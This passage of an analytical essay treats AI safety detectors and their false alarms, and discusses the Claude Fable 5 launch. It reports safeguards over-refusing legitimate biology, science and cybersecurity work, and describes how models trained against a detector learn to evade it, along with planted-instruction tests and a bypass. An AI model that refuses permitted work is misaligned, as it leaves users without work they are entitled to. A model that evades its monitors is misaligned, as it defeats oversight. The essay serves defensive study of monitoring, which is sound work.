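m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

If each detector misses 10% of attacks, the pair misses 1% when their errors are unrelated, 5.5% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and 10% when their errors always coincide. Two activation-based anomaly detectors would be a poor pair, because their results were closely correlated in the experiments with quirky models. A probe and a text classifier should do better, as Anthropic found with recorded jailbreaks. OpenAI combines activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and people.

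How the detectors are combined matters as much as which ones are used. The formula applies when either detector's alarm is enough to trigger the handler, so the false alarms of both add up. In a cascade, an attack needs to get past only the first stage. ρ is estimated from attacks that people have already tried, but an attacker who adapts will look for inputs that both detectors miss. A low correlation on past attacks makes that search harder but doesn't guarantee that it will fail.

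Training a model against a detector can teach it to evade that detector, so Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping another detector out of training. If the detector used in training stops firing while the held-out one keeps firing, the model has probably learned to evade the first. The held-out detector should be of a different kind, because one trained on the same data in the same way may fail in the same cases. It also becomes less reliable if a developer changes the training each time it fires, until it stops, because this makes it part of the training.

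Wehner and Fritz found that retraining a probe afterwards often did about as well as holding several in reserve. Retraining requires fresh labelled examples from the new model. These are easy to get for toxicity, which is visible in the text, but hard to get for deception, where the lack of reliable labels is why people want a probe.

Rate limits and account bans reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make, without changing the detector. If one attempt in 1,000 gets through, an attacker with 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of success. If the service closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance is 2%. With 50 accounts the attacker is back to 1,000 attempts, so the protection depends mostly on how hard it is to open new accounts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists monitoring and account enforcement after launch among the company's safeguards. Bans don't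 protect a model that people can download. They can also shut out honest users, since someone who sends 50 requests a day and sets off a false alarm on 1% of them reaches 20 alarms in 40 days. A person should probably review the account before the service closes it.

Developers need to retrain detectors on discovered attacks, but this generalises less than one might hope. Three of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated, including circuit breakers, rely on training against examples of attacks or harmful output. A patch can also add false alarms, as happened when Anthropic patched the gap that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5. Developers should leave some discovered attacks out of the retraining so that they can test the patched detector on attacks it wasn't trained on.

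How much retraining achieves depends on speed. Suppose an attacker needs f hours to find a new way through, the company needs r hours to notice and fix it, and he then starts again. He has a working attack for a share

r / (f + r)

of the time. If f is 30 hours and r is a week, that is 85%. If the company needs only six hours, it is 17%, with the same detector and the same attacker. The hours in r include the time before anyone notices, and a successful attack sets off no alarm, so the company has to learn of it some other way, such as a bounty report or a later review of stored conversations.

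## How many false alarms can a deployment tolerate?

Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million exchanges a day and one in 100,000 is harmful, or 1,000 a day. Its detector catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and has a false positive rate of 0.05%, about the flag rate of Anthropic's latest classifiers in their shadow deployment. Every day it raises 900 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so its precision is under 2%. At a false positive rate of 5%, it would raise about five million false alarms a day, and about one alarm in 5,600 would be true.

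| False positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 900 | 5,000,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.38% (Anthropic's 2025 classifiers) | 900 | 380,000 | 0.24% |
| 0.05% | 900 | 50,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.001% | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |

If π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

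When π is tiny, nearly all alarms are false, and catching more of the harmful exchanges barely raises precision. Catching all 1,000 would raise it from 1.8% to 2.0%, while halving the false positive rate instead would raise it to 3.5%.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 1999 about intrusion detection, software that searches a computer system's records for signs of a break-in. In his example, a system produces a million records a day, 20 of which come from attacks. Even a detector that catches all 20 needs a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. Axelsson concluded that such a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

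The base rate π is also the number a company knows least about, because it can't count the harmful exchanges that don't set off an alarm. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful instead of one in 100,000, the same detector would have a precision of 15%.

### When is an alarm worth acting on?

An alarm that is nearly always false can still be worth acting on if a miss costs far more than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that a particular exchange is harmful, C_false the cost of acting on a harmless exchange, and C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through. Acting costs (1 − p) · C_false on average, and doing nothing costs p · C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

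p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a wrong refusal costs $1 in annoyance and lost business, and a harmful answer does $2,000 of damage on average, the service should refuse whenever the probability p that its answer would be harmful is above 0.05%. This threshold follows from a standard result in decision theory.

For a handler that prevents only a share e of the harm, the rule uses e · C_miss in place of C_miss. The table applies the rule to four handlers, using invented costs and the same $2,000 for a miss. The last column gives the false positive rate at which false alarms cost as much as the harm the handler prevents, assuming that the detector catches 90% of harmful exchanges and that one exchange in 100,000 is harmful.

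| Handler | Cost of a false alarm | Harm prevented | Act when p is above | Break-even false positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fall back to a weaker model | $0.10 | 80% | 0.006% | 14% |
| Refuse | $1 | 100% | 0.05% | 1.8% |
| Hold the answer for a reviewer | $5 | 100% | 0.25% | 0.36% |
| Close the account | $200 | 100% | 9.1% | 0.009% |

With these costs, a 5% false positive rate is affordable if each alarm triggers a fallback, but not if it triggers a refusal. Refusals would cost $5 million a day to prevent $1.8 million of damage. Closing an account on every alarm would be a bad idea even with a false positive rate of 0.05%.

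The break-even rate is the highest false positive rate a deployment can tolerate, but the best rate is usually well below it. Suppose the service refuses flagged requests and lowers its threshold, so that the false positive rate rises from 0.05% to 0.5% and the detection rate from 90% to 95%. Each day, the change catches 50 more harmful exchanges, which prevents $100,000 of damage, but it also adds 450,000 wrong refusals, which cost $450,000. The company loses $350,000 a day by making the change, even though the alarm as a whole still prevents $1.9 million of damage for $500,000 in wrong refusals.

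The rule also requires a probability, and a detector's score usually isn't one. A probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests may be well calibrated on that mixture, where a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. In traffic where one request in 100,000 is harmful, the same score means odds of about 99 to 100,000, or a probability of 0.1%. In the table, that is enough to justify a refusal. A score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of 0.009%, which justifies only a fallback.

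For the same reason, an alarm from a hospital's long-standing account is weaker evidence of harm than one from an account opened this morning. If one request in ten million from established customers is harmful, a request that triggers the detector in the opening example has only a 0.018% chance of being harmful. If one in a thousand from new accounts is harmful, the chance is 64%. Anthropic uses account trust signals to reduce false positives on its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models. Using these signals adds little overhead and leaves the detector unchanged, but it also makes trusted accounts more valuable to steal.

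C_miss is the hardest value to set. Few people would put a number on the harm from a biological weapon, and under the rule, a developer who sets C_miss high enough should block every request on the subject. Anthropic came close to blocking every biology request when it launched Claude Fable 5.

### Reviewers who see mostly false alarms

When people review alarms, the limit is often the number of reviewers rather than the cost per alarm. If a reviewer can check 100 alarms a day, at a little under five minutes each, the detector in the opening example needs about 509 reviewers. At a 5% false positive rate, it needs 50,000 reviewers.

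A company with 20 reviewers can check 2,000 alarms a day. If it picks them at random from the 50,900, the reviewers will see about 35 of the 900 true ones. The company could raise the threshold instead. To keep all 900 true alarms within the limit, it would need a false positive rate of 0.0011%, but a threshold high enough to achieve that rate would almost certainly miss many of them.

A second detector is the more promising option. If it passes on 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, the reviewers receive 810 true alarms and 500 false ones, which 14 people can handle. The real result would probably be worse, because requests that one detector misclassified are harder than average for the next.

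Reviewers also change their behaviour when most alarms are false. Hospitals have studied this effect, which they call alarm fatigue, for decades. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 77 intensive-care beds over 31 days. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms that the researchers checked by hand, about 89% were false.

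Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly after a run of alarms that needed no action. Busy shifts might produce both more alarms and slower nurses, so the study doesn't prove that the false alarms caused the delay. Still, missed alarms can do severe harm. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned in 2013 that it had received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal.

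False alarms are much more common with the chatbot detector than in a hospital. At a precision of 1.8%, a reviewer would typically dismiss dozens of false alarms for each true one. If reviewers also dismiss half of the true alarms out of habit, the system as a whole catches 45% of harmful cases, even though the detector still catches 90% when tested alone. A company can measure how many true alarms its reviewers dismiss by adding known harmful cases to the queue and counting how many they catch.

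### Can a developer hit the rate it chose?

The arithmetic so far assumes that a developer can choose a false positive rate and get it. Gao (2026) tested this assumption in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* for probes that monitor language models and agents, and found that it often did not hold.

An agent's monitor may check every step of a task, and a false alarm at any step can interrupt the task, so the false alarm rate per task can be much higher than the rate per check. If each check has a false positive rate of 5% and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22.6% over five checks, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. If the checks are not independent, the chance over ten could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, so the rate per check alone doesn't determine the rate per task. To keep false alarms to 5% of ten-step tasks, independent checks would each need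 a false positive rate of about 0.5%.

The threshold also has to come from enough data. Suppose a developer sets it at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. The true false positive rate will exceed 5% only if all m cases happened to fall in the lower 95% of scores, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 5%, so

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

and she needs at least 59 cases. A 10% limit needs 29. By the same formula, a limit of 0.05% needs about 5,990.

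A large chatbot service can easily meet that last requirement. When one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, 5,990 random exchanges from different users will almost always be harmless, so nobody has to label them. An agent developer may have far fewer independent cases, because ten runs of the same task count as one. Neither can measure the detection rate from harmless cases alone.

Gao ran four tests of monitors with thresholds fixed in advance. The first used high-stakes messages like those in McKenzie and colleagues' probe study. In the second, monitors predicted whether a small Llama model would refuse a request. In the third, an agent running on Qwen2.5 7B read a tool result containing a planted instruction, and before the agent's next action the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry it out. In the fourth, monitors predicted whether a browser agent would fail its task. The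 monitors read activations, the visible text, or both.

| Test and monitor | AUROC | Detected, 5% setting | False alarms, 5% setting | Detected, 10% setting | False alarms, 10% setting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High-stakes messages, combined | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals, combined | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| Planted instructions, text | 0.786 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
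| Planted instructions, last-token activation | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| Planted instructions, combined | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| Planted instructions, mean activation | 0.922 (single attempts) | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Browser failures, last-token activation | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The mean-activation probe had the highest AUROC on planted instructions but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at its 5% setting. With 100 harmless cases, Gao's method set that threshold at the second-highest score, so two harmless cases with unusually high scores were enough to put it above every unsafe case. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe because its AUROC is for single attempts, while its detection rate is for whole cases of up to ten attempts. The study leaves this pair out of its main chart for that reason.

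The other monitors on the same test had the opposite problem. Their thresholds were meant to give false alarms on at most 10% of cases, but the monitors raised them on 18.7% to 20.0%. This is unlikely to be chance. The last-token probe raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases, which would happen only 0.17% of the time if the cases used to set the threshold and the test cases came from the same distribution. Both sets came from the same benchmark, with the same agent and frozen code, but from different user tasks. A deployed detector will face much larger differences.

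The browser test had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few even for a 10% limit on false alarms, so the monitor set no threshold and never raised an alarm. A dashboard would have shown a false positive rate of zero, which could be mistaken for success.

The averages also hid where the false alarms occurred. At the 5% setting, the text monitor's false positive rate on planted instructions was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in the messaging program Slack, where both of its false alarms occurred. Two alarms are too few to estimate a rate for Slack users, but a company that looked only at the overall figure wouldn't know to check whether they get more false alarms.

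Choosing a detector by AUROC can mean choosing the wrong one. In an exploratory experiment on refusals, Gao trained a monitor specifically to do well at low false positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught more refusals (81.1% instead of 77.8%) with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% setting reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

These results don't show that probes make bad alarms in general. On high-stakes messages at the 5% setting, adding activations to the text monitor raised detection from 37.8% to 64.2%. The planted-instruction test used one small model and one type of attack, and its 38 unsafe cases fell short of the 40 that Gao had required in advance. Running each case ten times also makes false alarms more likely than running it once. With one attempt per case, the text monitor caught 64.3% at the 10% setting, with 8.8% false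 alarms. The study didn't measure the cost of reviewing alarms or the effect of attackers who adapt, so we can't tell from it whether any of these monitors would be worth deploying.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic set Claude Fable 5's safeguards cautiously, accepting a high false alarm rate so that it could release the model sooner. In its launch post of June 9, 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Claude Opus 4.8.

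The same alarms give a higher rate when counted per session than per exchange. If a session has 20 exchanges and alarms are independent, flagging 5% of sessions corresponds to flagging about 0.26% of exchanges. That is still around five times the 0.05% that Anthropic's classifiers for weapons questions had flagged, but Fable 5's safeguards covered far more subjects.

Users quickly noticed the false alarms. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Fortune (2026). The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes bug reports of harmless requests that set off the safeguards on the first turn. One report came from Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at a Gates Foundation institute. The headline is misleading because the 5% covers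 safeguards triggering for any reason. A greeting could set off an alarm because the classifiers also read files and stored memories, which might explain these reports.

Independent testers found that false alarms were much more common on some tasks than on others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected their results. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, found that Fable 5 fell back in about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, the model refused about 35% of tasks. Vals AI, another tester, found that the safeguards stopped nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

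Vals AI scored the model twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science exam questions with known answers, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model's rank dropped from second to 94th. The safeguards must have stopped more than a third of those questions.

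Benchmarks contain far more hard science than ordinary conversations do, so these rates are a poor guide to the typical user's experience. They are a better guide to what a chemist or a biologist would have experienced, and for those users the "under 5% of sessions" figure was nearly meaningless.

Whether all of these count as false alarms depends on what the detector is for. Anthropic describes debugging and log analysis as benign uses that the cybersecurity classifiers should allow. It calls penetration testing "high-risk dual use", and the classifiers are meant to block it even though security professionals do it every day. Low-risk work such as scanning public servers falls between the two, and Anthropic says it blocks a large fraction of it as a safety margin. If a professional is blocked while testing her own employer's network, Anthropic would count the alarm as correct even though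 she would consider it false.

There is a reasonable defence of launching this way. If the system sends a biologist to Opus 4.8, she gets the model she would have used if Anthropic had held Fable 5 back, while everyone else gets the better one. However, she loses time when an alarm interrupts a long task, and she has a harder time knowing which model produced a result.

The suspension from June 12 to July 1 shows that a miss can have serious consequences even when it does little direct harm. The bypass that Amazon's researchers found was minor by Anthropic's account, but the US government's response left every user without Fable 5 for 19 days. At a 5% fallback rate, it would take more than a year to lose as many sessions to a weaker model. For a company in this position, C_miss includes the government's reaction as well as the attacker's gain.

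### Retuning and charges

On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had blocked almost all biology at launch because misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. To build the new classifier, Anthropic rewrote the rules with detailed exemptions for benign uses, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained.

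Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly pass, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to Claude Opus 5. The company says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

An 85% cut in fallbacks could come from a better detector or from a more permissive one. Anthropic says that the new classifier is better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones and still generally triggers on harmful content, but the announcement gives no detection rate for either version. The number of fallbacks alone can't show whether the classifier misses more harmful requests. In the opening example, true alarms make up 1.8% of the total, so losing all of them would reduce the total by only 1.8%, which nobody watching it would notice.

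Newer figures have the same limitation. Some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1, released on September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Axios also reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, which is probably the August improvement again rather than a further cut.

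By then, Anthropic had started to lose business over the complaints. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This resembles alarm fatigue, except that users who tire of false alarms can switch to another company's model, which may have weaker safeguards.

False alarms remain common in some fields. On its help page, which now also covers Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells people doing routine cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates.

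As of September 2026, a false alarm can also cost the user money. Anthropic charges for a refusal that arrives before any output if the classifier flagged the request for biology, development of competing AI models, or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, but not if it flagged the request for cybersecurity or general harms. If a classifier stops an answer midway, the user pays for the input and the text already sent, whatever the category.

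The purpose is to make large-scale attacks on the safeguards more expensive. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused 2,000-token request costs two cents, so 10,000 failed attempts cost $200, which won't discourage a serious attacker. If the attacker has to resend a 100,000-token conversation each time, 10,000 attempts would cost $10,000, before any discount for repeated text.

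Charging raises C_false, so it makes sense only where false alarms are rare, and Anthropic chose the categories on that basis. Its help page refers to the categories with the lowest false positive rates, while its developer documentation refers to low volumes of false positives. A category can produce few false positives because few people ask about it, even if the classifier is wrong about most of those who do.

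Biology is also the category where the definition of a false alarm matters most. If a virologist asks a legitimate question that falls under the dual-use rules, Anthropic's definition doesn't count the refusal as a false positive. She pays for the refused request and, if she has fallback switched on, for the weaker model's answer.
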